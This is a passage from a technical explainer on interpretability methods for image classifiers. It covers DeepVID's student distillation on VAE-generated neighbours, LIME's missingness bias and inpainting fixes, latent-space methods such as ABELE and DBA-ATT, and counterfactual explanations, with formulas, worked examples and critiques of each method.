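where $c$ runs over the classes. The patent's general formula for distillation also has a term for true labels, but nobody has labelled the generated images, and the pseudocode gives the student only the neighbours, the teacher's logits and the temperature. This suits a diagnosis, because true labels would pull the student away from the teacher's mistakes.

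The last line displays the result as two columns of pictures with one row per class. The first column shows each class's weight map, with higher weights in lighter shades. The second shows what might be called contribution maps, where each weight is multiplied by the brightness of the same pixel in $x$. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and weights of 0.5 for "9" and −0.3 for "4" adds 0.4 to the logit for 9 and subtracts 0.24 from the logit for 4.

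The program scales each weight map separately but scales the contribution maps together. A class with tiny weights can therefore have a weight map as vivid as that of a class with large weights, so users can compare brightness between classes only in the contribution maps. The background of an MNIST image is black, with a value of 0, so it contributes nothing whatever its weights are. A contribution map can therefore show that a stroke counts in favour of a 9 but not that a gap counts in favour of a 4, which the user has to look for in the weight maps.

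### Teachers, data and settings

The inventors describe DeepVID with teachers for digits, sketches and faces. An epoch, in the table, is one pass through the training images.

| Data | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 10 classes | LeNet, 20 epochs | 98.57% | VAE, 10 latent dimensions, 150 epochs |
| QuickDraw sketches, 10 classes | LeNet, 20 epochs | 89.73% | VAE, 10 latent dimensions, 150 epochs |
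| CelebA faces, 8 classes | VGG16, 100 epochs | 93.74% | DFC-VAE, 100 latent dimensions, 50 epochs |

LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and VGG16 is a much deeper one from 2014. The sketches come from an online drawing game by Google. Each class has 11,000 of them, the same size as MNIST digits. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The inventors cropped the photographs, shrank them to 64 by 64 colour pixels, and made eight classes from the combinations of the three labels male, blond hair and glasses. For instance, one class is men with blond hair and glasses, and another is people with none of the three labels. Some of these classes are presumably very small, so the overall accuracy could be high despite poor results on them.

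Each data set has 10,000 test images. If the accuracies are for those images, the teachers made about 143 mistakes on digits, 1,027 on sketches and 626 on faces. An analyst could look through all the misclassified digits in an afternoon, but would need a way to choose which misclassified sketches to examine.

A simple VAE with ten latent dimensions was enough for digits and sketches. For faces, DeepVID uses a variant called DFC-VAE with 100 latent dimensions, so that the reconstructions keep more detail. DFC-VAE feeds the original and the reconstruction into another trained network and reduces the differences between that network's internal responses to them.

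By default, DeepVID generates 512 neighbours within a 15% band and trains the student for 10 epochs at a temperature of 10, in batches of 128. Generating the neighbours and training the student takes less than half a second on a modern laptop for digits and sketches, and about 19 seconds for faces. Speed matters because the inventors expect users to change the settings and retrain the student several times.

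### Diagnosing a misread digit

An analyst begins with two overviews of the test images. One is a t-SNE scatterplot based on the responses of the teacher's final layers. Each dot is an image, coloured by its true label, so a dot whose colour differs from the rest of its cluster is probably an image that the teacher misclassified. The other is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each prediction. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal, and the cell in the row for 4 and the column for 9 shows how many 4s the teacher classified as 9s.

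The analyst can bring up thumbnails of those 4s by clicking on that cell or by drawing a loop around their dots on the scatterplot. Clicking on a thumbnail then shows a bar chart of the teacher's probabilities for that image. Probabilities of 0.51 for 9 and 0.47 for 4 suggest an ambiguous digit, while 0.98 for 9 suggests that the teacher is responding to something a person would overlook.

The user next examines the image's latent vector. The interface draws one axis for each dimension, marks the image's value on it, and shades the band from which the neighbours will come. The original image and the VAE's reconstruction appear beside the axes. Dragging a mark along its axis changes the reconstruction, which shows the user what that dimension controls. For MNIST, the patent gives boldness and slant as examples. The user can also set the band on any axis by hand, and so should be able to produce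 neighbours that differ only in slant by narrowing nine of the bands almost to nothing.

Comparing the original with the reconstruction is important because a VAE tends to reproduce what is common in its training data and smooth out what is unusual. If the teacher misread a 4 because of an odd hook on one stroke, and the reconstruction lacks the hook, the neighbours will probably lack it too. The student would then approximate how the teacher handles ordinary 4s, and its explanation would miss the cause of the mistake. It is therefore sensible to run the teacher on the reconstruction as well. If the teacher labels it correctly, the neighbours are unsuitable for diagnosing the mistake.

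Once the neighbours look right, the user generates all 512, and the interface displays 144 of them, evenly spaced and in order. The user can scan them from the top left to the bottom right to see what changes across the band. The user then trains the student and compares its bar chart with the teacher's. If the charts are similar, the user moves on to the maps. In the patent's example, the student gives its highest probability to 9, and the inventors trace this to the light pixels in the contribution map for 9.

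### Turning a 4 into a 9

A band around a single image may not include the most informative images. If the teacher is confident about a digit, it may give all 512 neighbours the same label, and the student learns nothing about the teacher's decision boundary between that digit and another. DeepVID can avoid this by morphing one image into another.

The user selects two images that the teacher labels differently, such as a 4 and a 9. The program encodes both and moves in a straight line between their latent vectors:

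$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_4 + t\,z_9, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The decoded images run from the VAE's reconstruction of the 4 to its reconstruction of the 9. If the teacher labels both correctly, its prediction must change somewhere between them. The student trains on the whole sequence, so it has to reproduce that change.

The patent also plots the teacher's probabilities across 512 generated images, with one curve per class. In a morph from 4 to 9, the curve for 4 should fall as the curve for 9 rises, and the teacher assigns 4 and 9 equal probability at the image where the curves cross. A third curve that rises in the middle would mean that the morph passes through shapes the teacher classifies as another digit. The plot doesn't require a student because the curves come directly from the teacher.

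The student's job is to show which pixels go with the change. For a linear student at a temperature of 1, the odds of 9 against 4 depend only on the difference between the two weight maps:

$$\log\frac{q_9}{q_4} = (w_9 - w_4)\cdot x + (b_9 - b_4)$$

Ink raises the odds of a 9 over a 4 where $w_9 - w_4$ is positive and lowers them where it is negative. For a 4 with an open top, the most positive region should be the gap that a 9 closes. The interface shows the two weight maps separately, so the user has to subtract one from the other by eye. This works only roughly because the program scales each map on its own.

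Wang and colleagues also ran case studies with deep learning experts. They report that these and their other evaluations validate DeepVID's effectiveness, though approval from experts is fairly weak evidence that a tool helps people find faults. The example screens in the patent illustrate enlarging the maps for particular classes, changing one latent dimension and generating new neighbours, and morphing between two images. For one of the morphs, the inventors compare a weight map to a filter that lets through the features of its class and blocks the rest. This describes the student's arithmetic well, but whether the teacher filters the image in the same way depends on how well the neighbours constrain the student's weights.

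### When the student disagrees with the teacher

The inventors advise users not to trust the student's maps if its probabilities differ noticeably from the teacher's. They suggest changing the temperature, the band width or other settings and retraining the student. The program could also search a grid of settings automatically.

Narrowing the band should make the teacher easier for a linear student to copy, but the explanation then covers fewer images. If the band is too narrow, the neighbours hardly differ and there is little left to explain.

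At a high temperature, a student can match the teacher's softened probabilities quite closely and still have a visibly different bar chart, assuming that the chart shows ordinary probabilities. Take the 9 from the earlier example, with logits of 8 for 9, 6 for 4 and 2 for 7, and suppose that the other seven digits have a logit of 0. At a temperature of 10, the teacher's probability for 9 is 0.18. If the student's probability is off by only 0.01, its logit for 9 is off by about 0.7, which roughly doubles or halves the odds of a 9 at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature reduces this problem but gives unlikely classes less weight in the student's training. A very high temperature has the opposite effect and overemphasises irrelevant classes, according to the DeepVID paper.

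The program can also report the student's training loss as a measure of its agreement with the teacher on the neighbours, but the raw number is hard to interpret. A student with all its weights at zero gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so its cross-entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.303. For the 9 above, a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still have a cross-entropy of 2.253, because the teacher's softened probabilities are so spread out. The two values differ by only 0.05. The KL divergence would be better to report, since it is zero for a perfect copy.

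This advice catches students that copy the teacher badly, but not those that copy it well on the neighbours for the wrong reasons. Some features of DeepVID's design make such students likely. The following points are inferred from the pseudocode and default settings, not from experimental results.

### All the neighbours lie on one line

The formula for the neighbours moves every latent dimension at the same time and by the same share of its band. It can be rewritten as

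$$z^{(i)} = z + t_i B, \qquad t_i = \frac{i}{n} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Only $t_i$ changes from one neighbour to the next, so all 512 latent vectors lie on a single straight line. If high values of one dimension mean bold strokes and high values of another mean a strong slant, the neighbours range from thin and upright to bold and slanted, and none is bold and upright.

The direction of the line is also arbitrary. Bands on ten axes form a ten-dimensional box with 512 diagonals, and the formula always uses the diagonal on which all the values rise together. The sign of a latent dimension has no meaning, though. If the second dimension were reversed, so that high values meant an upright digit, the VAE would have the same training loss, but the program would produce neighbours that ranged from thin and slanted to bold and upright. The student could therefore learn different things about the same image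 and the same teacher from two equally good VAEs.

A simplified morph shows why this is a problem. Suppose that only two pixels differ between a 4 and a 9. Pixel A is in the gap at the top, and pixel B is beside the tail, because this particular 9 happens to lean more than this 4. Both pixels brighten from 0 to 1 together during the morph. Suppose also that the teacher ignores B, and that its logit for 9 minus its logit for 4 is $8A - 4$. Three students fit this teacher perfectly on every image in the morph:

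| Student's score for 9 over 4 | Start (A = 0, B = 0) | Middle (A = 0.5, B = 0.5) | End (A = 1, B = 1) | Gap closed, tail unchanged (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8A − 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4A + 4B − 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8B − 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

They differ only on the image in the last column, which isn't in the morph. Because the two pixels are always equal, gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount and finds the student in the middle row. The map then gives half the credit to the tail, which the teacher ignores, even though the bar charts agree perfectly. In a real morph, the pixels don't brighten by exactly the same amount, so the data contain some information that separates them, but the student has to learn it from small differences, which takes much longer.

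A morph follows a line by design, and the user chooses its two ends. The neighbours of a single image have no such reason to stay on a line, and the patent allows other methods. It describes the default as uniform sampling within the band, which could mean that each dimension varies independently, but the same sentence refers to the line formula. The interface also sorts the neighbours in increasing order of their latent vectors, an order that points along this line have but points scattered through ten dimensions usually lack.

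One alternative in the patent is to try every combination of values from the ten axes. With two values per axis this takes 1,024 images, which is practical, and with three it takes 59,049. For the faces, which have 100 dimensions, even two values per axis would take about $10^{30}$ images. Drawing a random value for each dimension is simpler and works with any number of neighbours. In the example, it would produce images with a closed gap and an unchanged tail if different latent dimensions control the gap and the lean.

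### More weights than the neighbours can determine

Even with independent sampling, there would be too few neighbours to determine the student's weights from their scores alone. For MNIST, the student learns 785 numbers for each class (784 weights and a constant) from 512 neighbours. However varied the neighbours are, there are at least 273 independent ways to change these numbers without changing the class's score on any neighbour. For the faces, the student reads 12,288 colour values (64 × 64 × 3), so there are at least 11,777 such ways.

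The real number is higher still, because the neighbours are much less varied than that. Within a small enough band, the decoder is roughly linear, so moving along a line in latent space changes the image in roughly one way, and sampling ten latent dimensions independently changes it in roughly ten ways. The teacher's responses to ten kinds of change can't determine 784 separate weights, however many neighbours the program generates. A linear student that took the ten latent values as input instead of the pixels would have only 11 numbers to learn for each class. Independently sampled neighbours could easily determine those, but users could interpret the student only if they knew what each latent dimension did.

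Many different weight maps therefore fit the teacher's outputs almost equally well, and the training procedure decides which of them appears on the screen. In the run that the inventors illustrate, the weights start at zero and the program uses plain gradient descent. Each update then adds the current batch of neighbours to the map for class $c$, with each neighbour weighted by how far the student's probability for $c$ falls short of the teacher's:

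$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \frac{\eta}{T}\;\operatorname{mean}_i\Big[\big(p_c^{(i)} - q_c^{(i)}\big)\,x^{(i)}\Big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Because the weights start at zero, the final map is a combination of neighbour images, some added and some subtracted.

At the first update for the 9 with the logits above, the student gives every digit a probability of 0.1, while the teacher's softened probability for 9 is about 0.18 on all of these very similar images. The update therefore adds a faint picture of the average neighbour to the map for 9. It subtracts the same picture from the maps for the seven digits with a logit of 0, whose softened probabilities are about 0.08. After one step, the map for 9 looks like a 9, whichever strokes the teacher relied on. Users may well find such a map convincing because it has the shape they expected.

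Further training can correct this, but the default settings don't allow much of it. With 512 neighbours in batches of 128, an epoch has four updates, so ten epochs have 40. At a high temperature, each update closes a share of the remaining gap between student and teacher of roughly

$$\frac{\eta\, S}{K\,T^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $S$ measures how strong a pattern is in the neighbours. For the average image, $S$ is the sum of its squared pixel values, which is about 88 for a typical MNIST digit. For the differences between neighbours, $S$ is their average squared distance from the average image, which is much smaller. Suppose that it is 4 and that the learning rate is 0.5. After 40 updates, the student has closed more than 80% of the gap in the average score, but only about 8% of the gap in how the score changes from one neighbour to the next. Only those changes can reveal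 which strokes the teacher responds to.

These figures depend heavily on the learning rate, which the inventors don't list among the settings for users to tune. They would also change with a different optimiser, or if the loss included the factor $T^2$ that Hinton and colleagues recommended. But training takes less than half a second, so there is little reason to stop after 40 updates. Raising the number of epochs from 10 to 1,000 would make the student much better at following the differences between neighbours, although the weights would still not be unique.

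The starting weights also affect the final maps. The corner pixels of an MNIST image are black in nearly every neighbour, so their weights never change. The map therefore has a clean background if the weights start at zero and a speckled one if they start at random values. Random starting weights can also persist elsewhere in the maps, because adding the same picture to all ten weight maps doesn't change any softmax probability. The updates to the ten maps sum to zero at every pixel, so training preserves the average of the starting maps. The illustrated run started from zero, but the inventors give random weights as the default.

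A user can check for these effects by training the student several times from different random weights. Anything that changes between runs while the bar charts stay the same comes from the starting weights, not the teacher. A feature that appears every time may still be part of the neighbours' average shape, so the user should also alter those pixels and run the teacher on the altered image. In a similar experiment on the whole MNIST test set, removing the pixels that each method ranked highest made the teacher's probability for the true class fall faster at first with DeepVID's rankings than with those of two saliency methods.

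## Why generate neighbouring images with a generative model?

DeepVID's student has a weight for every pixel, which is far more weights than the neighbouring images can determine. LIME's student is much smaller because it works with patches of the image instead of pixels. LIME also needs no generative model, since it makes neighbours by painting over some of the patches. But the painted images look nothing like ordinary photographs, which is the main reason to make neighbours with a generative model instead.

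### How LIME works

The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, starts by dividing the photograph $x$ into patches of similar colour. To make a neighbour, LIME picks some patches at random and paints them grey. A list $z'$ holds a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every grey one. The teacher classifies the painted image $z$, and the student has to predict the teacher's probability for one class, $f(z)$, from the list alone. The student is linear, so it has one weight per patch. The explanation is the student $g$ that solves

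$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the neighbour and the original, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A neighbour at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37 in the sum, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. $\Omega$ penalises complicated students, and for images it limits them to $K$ patches. Finding the best $K$ patches exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen patches by least squares.

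If the teacher's probability falls by about 0.2 whenever LIME hides a certain patch, regardless of which other patches it hides, that patch gets a weight of about 0.2. In one example, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the patches with the highest weights for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran LIME with its defaults of 50 patches and 1,000 neighbours in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. That is plenty of data to fit about 50 weights, but the student can only describe the effect of a patch being present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

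### What painted patches do to the teacher

The weights are only as reliable as the teacher's answers on the painted images. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, the teacher gave the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832 on a photograph of one. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. When LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. It is much more likely that the teacher was reacting to the grey shapes than that the background matters more than the car. Of 100,000 painted images that LIME made from 200 photographs, about 20.5% got one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom.

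Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares of photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions drifted toward classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to its content. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues also ran LIME with eight different fill colours. The patches LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those for another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would have. Choosing black instead of grey could therefore give a user a quite different explanation of the same prediction.

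One can measure the bias by comparing how often the teacher predicts each class on clean and on masked images, with the KL divergence as the measure of the difference. Suppose that a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour", but only 20% of them after random masking. The bias is then

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

Some of this shift could be legitimate, since a mask may cover the tumour. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that their classifier still leaned toward "healthy" when they avoided masking the central area, where tumours were most likely.

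If the teacher is a vision transformer, an alternative to generating images is to leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. It's probably the best solution for vision transformers, but it requires access to the network's inputs after the image has been split into patches, and it doesn't work for convolutional networks. Retraining a convolutional network on masked images also helps, but then the explanation is of the retrained network, not the original.

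Sridhar and colleagues correct the teacher's logits with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, without changing the teacher itself. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the teacher's prediction on the clean one. This takes little compute, and it improved LIME's explanations on brain scans. However, the formula uses only the logits, so it can correct a general bias toward "healthy" but can't recover evidence that the teacher missed in a masked image. With 1,000 classes it would also have about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler version for such cases to avoid overfitting.

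### Filling the holes

The smallest change to LIME is to keep its patches but fill the hidden ones with plausible content, using an inpainter, a generative model guided by the rest of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen called their version LIME-G. To check that inpainting removes an object, they erased the bird from 1,000 photographs. A classifier still gave the right species for 26.4% of them when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out, and 8.9% when they inpainted it. Greying evidently leaves some information about the species in the bird's silhouette.

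In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced LIME-G's inpainter, DeepFill, with a newer one, LaMa, and named the result LILI. They compared the three methods by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a network's internal responses to altered images differ from its responses to real ones. The network was the same type as their teacher, InceptionV3, so the distance is a reasonable guide to how unfamiliar the altered images were to the teacher. They also ran each method ten times per photograph and measured how well the rankings of the top patches agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement.

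| Method | Fill for hidden patches | Distance from real images | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average colour of the patch | 30.5 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

Using a generative model does not guarantee realistic neighbours. LILI's neighbours were by far the most realistic, but LIME-G's were less realistic than LIME's. LIME-G was also the least consistent, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen had found it more consistent than LIME. The fill colour may explain part of this conflict. Agarwal and Nguyen painted the patches grey, while Lindl and colleagues used each patch's own average colour, which changes a photograph much less. They also used a different copy of DeepFill.

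An inpainter can also restore the object that LIME is supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, but the masks left a thin rim of them visible, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in from that rim. Widening each mask by a few pixels solved this. Inpainting can also add parts of the object when LIME hides the background. Agarwal and Nguyen found that DeepFill, given only a bird, filled the space around it with feathers and beaks.

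Inpainting can also make the student miss a feature that the teacher relies on, and a better inpainter won't solve this. The earlier teacher, for example, labels photographs "ship" whenever they contain open water. If LIME-G hides a patch of water beside a hull, a good inpainter will paint more water. The teacher's score hardly changes, so the student gives the water almost no weight, even though the prediction depends on it entirely. Inpainting tests how the score changes when a patch is replaced with something likely given the rest of the picture, and for many backgrounds that is more of the same background. A user who suspects the background should therefore replace it with a different one instead of letting the inpainter choose.

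Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, give the most realistic fills and can follow such instructions. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses one to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone images. However, diffusion models are slow. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because LIME typically needs 1,000 filled images per explanation, which would take a diffusion model almost 17 minutes even at one second per image. Diffusion therefore suits a few deliberate edits better than the large random samples used to train a student.

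### Changing the whole image

DeepVID generates neighbours by sampling in a latent space, without using patches. Each neighbour is a complete new image, so there are no holes to fill, and neighbours can differ in slant, thickness or colour tone as well as in which objects are present. Other researchers have used this idea to build quite different student models.

Hua, Ge and Zhang (2024), in *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-label Distillation*, applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their VAE has 500 latent dimensions, with means $\mu$ and spreads $\Sigma$. Adding random noise $\varepsilon_i$ gives the latent vectors of 1,000 neighbours:

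$$z_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i\, \Sigma$$

The method then relabels each decoded image. The new label $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher predicts the same class as for the original photograph, and 0 if it predicts any other. A linear student with two classes learns from these labels and from the teacher's probabilities, with the loss

$$L = \sum_i \Big( 0.7\,\lVert P_S(x_i) - P_T(x_i)\rVert_2 + 0.3\,\lvert f_S(x_i) - y_i\rvert \Big)$$

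$P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $f_S$ is the student's prediction. The saliency map is the student's weights laid over the photograph.

Relabelling reduces a problem with 1,000 classes to whether the teacher keeps its prediction. This is convenient, but it discards information that would help with diagnosis. If the teacher classifies one neighbour of a husky image as a wolf and another as a teapot, both get a 0, so the map can't show what separates a husky from a wolf in particular.

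The student also has too few neighbours for the number of weights it must learn, and the shortage is worse than in DeepVID. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 150,528 weights per class and only 1,000 neighbours. The maps did well in tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels, but the neighbours alone can't have determined the maps.

The formula for the neighbours is also puzzling. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the original photograph from exactly this kind of draw. If the noise has its usual size, the 1,000 neighbours should be near-copies of one another, and the teacher should rarely classify them differently. It would do so often only if the noise were larger or the reconstruction lay close to a decision boundary.

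ABELE, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, avoids pixel weights. Its generator is an adversarial autoencoder. Like a VAE, this has an encoder and a decoder, but instead of the KL term it has a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell encoded images from random draws. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Afterwards the discriminator serves as a filter that rejects any latent vector it scores below 0.5. (It judges only the vector, so a blurry image can still get through.)

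To explain an image, ABELE first encodes it as latent numbers (four for an MNIST digit). It then searches for neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. It ensures that the teacher gives some neighbours the same label as the original and others a different one. ABELE then trains a decision tree to predict the teacher's labels from the latent numbers. Because the tree has so few inputs, the neighbours can determine it quite well.

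People can't interpret a rule such as "the third number is above 0.7", so ABELE decodes new images that satisfy the rule, and others that satisfy the nearest rule for a different label. In one case, the teacher classified a digit as a 9 as long as its loop stayed closed, but as a 4 when there was a gap at the top and as a 7 when the lower part was too thin. Users can check such examples directly because the labels come from the teacher. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, published in 2023, applies ABELE to images of skin lesions.

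ABELE's saliency map is less convincing. For each pixel, it shows the median difference between the original and the generated images with the same label. Guidotti and colleagues read a difference near zero as a sign that the pixel must stay as it is to keep the label. But the difference may also be near zero because the autoencoder never varies that pixel, as in the black corners of an MNIST image.

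When each student was tested on its own method's neighbours, ABELE's tree matched random forests better than LIME's student did, while LIME's student was slightly better at matching neural networks. These scores are hard to compare because a method whose neighbours are easier to match will look more faithful.

A third group of methods adds an autoencoder to LIME. *ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) uses the autoencoder only to weight the neighbours, which improves the measure of distance but leaves the neighbours as random perturbations. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) replaces ALIME's linear student with a tree and reports better stability and local agreement.

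*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) moves LIME's sampling into the latent space of a VAE. The student's inputs are named attributes, such as "smiling" or "blurry", which simple classifiers estimate from the latent vector. The student could in principle explain the sepia classifier if someone had labelled photographs as sepia.

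### Does the teacher treat the reconstruction like the original?

All of these latent methods explain the teacher's behaviour around a reconstruction of the image, which may differ from the original. Guidotti and colleagues report a typical pixel error of 43.6 on MNIST test images, about 17% of the range from black to white if their pixels run from 0 to 255. On small colour photographs, the autoencoder reproduced its training images (an error of 20.3) much better than test images (45.1).

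Pixel error doesn't show whether the difference matters to the teacher, though. As with DeepVID, a better check is to run the teacher on both versions. The simplest measure is the share of images that keep their label. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also average the change in the teacher's probability $c$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,c(x_i) - c(x_i')\,\big|$$

where $x_i'$ is the reconstruction of $x_i$. Here is an invented example with four digits and a teacher that only distinguishes 9s from 4s.

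| Digit | Probability of 9, original | Probability of 9, reconstruction | Change | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 | Yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | No |
| D | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes |

Three of the four digits keep their label, and the average change is 0.115. Digit C changes label only because it was already close to the boundary. Digit B is the more serious case, even though it keeps its label. Its log-odds of being a 9 fall from 2.20 to 0.32, so the reconstruction has lost about 85% of the evidence the teacher relied on. A student trained around this reconstruction could match the teacher on every neighbour and still miss the main reason for the prediction. Users should therefore check the change for the image they want to explain as well as the average.

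In an experiment with artificial pictures of flowers, only 74% kept their label after passing through an ordinary VAE. Vlassopoulos and colleagues raised this to 90% by computing the average change after every epoch and keeping the version with the smallest change. Adding the change to the VAE's loss made the latent space less linear, which is bad for a linear student. *DiffEx* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to study differences between cells under the microscope, does include such a term in its loss. It also gives the generator the teacher's scores as an input. This should help the reconstructions keep their scores, but it may do so partly by adding features that the teacher responds to and the original lacked.

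Vlassopoulos and colleagues evaluated their explanations only on images that kept their label. This is sensible, but it probably excludes many of the misclassified images that an analyst most wants to explain.

### Finding the detail that went missing

When the teacher's score changes, copying the original pixels back into the reconstruction one region at a time, and running the teacher after each change, helps show what the generator removed. If restoring the top of digit B raises the probability of a 9 from 0.58 to 0.88, that region contains most of the missing evidence. For photographs, blending the edges of the region works better, since a sharp patch in a blurry image is itself unusual.

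Hua and colleagues say that the clarity of the generated images is "not our focus". Blurry images might be good enough for telling a dog from a bus, but ImageNet has many breeds of dog that differ in small details. If blur alone changes the classifier's prediction from one terrier to another, nearly all the neighbours get the label 0, and the student has almost no examples of the prediction it's supposed to explain.

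The teacher's score may be lower because the generator has lost information or only because the teacher wasn't trained on images in the generator's style. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) separates the two possibilities by training classifiers on original images, on their latent codes and on decoded reconstructions. If a classifier trained on reconstructions scores as well on reconstructions as one trained on originals scores on originals, the generator has kept the information needed for the task. If it scores lower, the generator has probably lost some of that information. This checks the generator in general, and it can't rule out that the teacher used a lost detail that the new classifier didn't need.

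### Features that change together

A latent direction often changes more than the attribute it is named after. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of a data set in which all the men have short hair and all the women have long hair. Moving along the "male" direction then also shortens hair, so the student can't separate the effects of the two attributes on the teacher's output.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues' own results on celebrity photographs may have this problem. The teacher had to separate smiling women from everyone else, and the students gave weight to "smiling" and "male", but also to "open mouth" and "blurry". The researchers concluded that the teacher was improperly sensitive to the last two. For "open mouth" this is uncertain, because people often open their mouths when they smile, so the direction for one probably includes some of the other.

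The user can check how well the neighbours separate two correlated features by counting the images that break the usual pairing. If 490 of 500 generated faces are either men with short hair or women with long hair, only the other ten help distinguish the effect of gender from that of hair length, so the student's weights for the two features are not very reliable. The user can then generate more of the rare combinations, or edit one feature while holding the other fixed and run the teacher on the result.

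### How far from the image should the neighbours be?

Neighbours that are too similar may never cross the decision boundary, and the student can still agree closely with the teacher on them. If the teacher gives 990 out of 1,000 neighbours the same label, a student that always predicts this label agrees with the teacher 99% of the time without having learned anything. The number of neighbours with each label is therefore as important to report as the agreement, and takes no extra work to compute.

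Moving farther from the image helps only up to a point. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) adds between 0.1 and 15 to eight of an autoencoder's 128 latent values. Small changes make no significant difference to the decoded image, while large ones degrade it and can turn it completely black. The teacher's label will eventually change, but it may change because the image no longer depicts anything.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore look for the boundary first. Their method, DBA-ATT, selects training images that are close to the original in latent space but that the teacher puts in the other class. It draws a line from the original to each of these images and repeatedly halves the segment on which the label changes until it locates the boundary. It then generates 500 neighbours around the nearest boundary point instead of around the original. It chooses the radius automatically by testing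 which student's weights point to the shortest way across the boundary.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues could test this against a known answer on the artificial flowers, because they had assigned the flowers to classes by two linear rules about features such as petal length and colour. The teacher had learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy. They compared each student's weights with whichever rule the weights matched better, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. DBA-ATT scored 0.93 on average, and the version of LIME that samples in latent space scored 0.72. Both had a nearly even mix of labels among their neighbours, so an even mix isn't enough to ensure a close match. This version of LIME spread its neighbours so widely that a linear student could explain only 21.7% of the variation in the teacher's probabilities.

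Sampling at the boundary isn't always the right choice, because it explains something different from sampling around the input, and the two explanations can disagree. Vlassopoulos and colleagues used both methods to explain one patient's prediction from a set of heart-disease records. The number of major vessels, one of the recorded measurements, counted strongly toward heart disease in the student trained at the boundary and strongly against it in LIME's student. The boundary student describes what would change the decision, while LIME's student describes how the probability varies around the patient's current measurements. For a misclassified image, sampling at the boundary is usually more useful, because the analyst wants to know what would have made the teacher classify it correctly.

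## How can edited images show what changes a classifier's decision?

A student trained near the teacher's decision boundary estimates what would change the teacher's label. A generative model can instead produce a counterfactual, a minimally changed version of the original image to which the teacher gives a different label. If a teacher classifies a 4 as a 9, the counterfactual might be the same 4 with a wider gap at the top, which the teacher classifies correctly. The teacher itself classifies the edited image, so the result doesn't depend on how well a student copied the teacher. However, it is hard to tell which changes affected the teacher's label and which were by-products of the generative model.

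Most methods minimise some version of the objective that Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, set out:

$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{M}} \; \lambda_c\, L\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

The first term is small when the teacher $f$ gives the edited image $x'$ the target label $y$. The second term keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of images that the generator can produce. A morph in DeepVID also crosses the decision boundary, but it moves toward a second image that the user picked, so it changes everything that differs between the two images.

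### Searching a latent space

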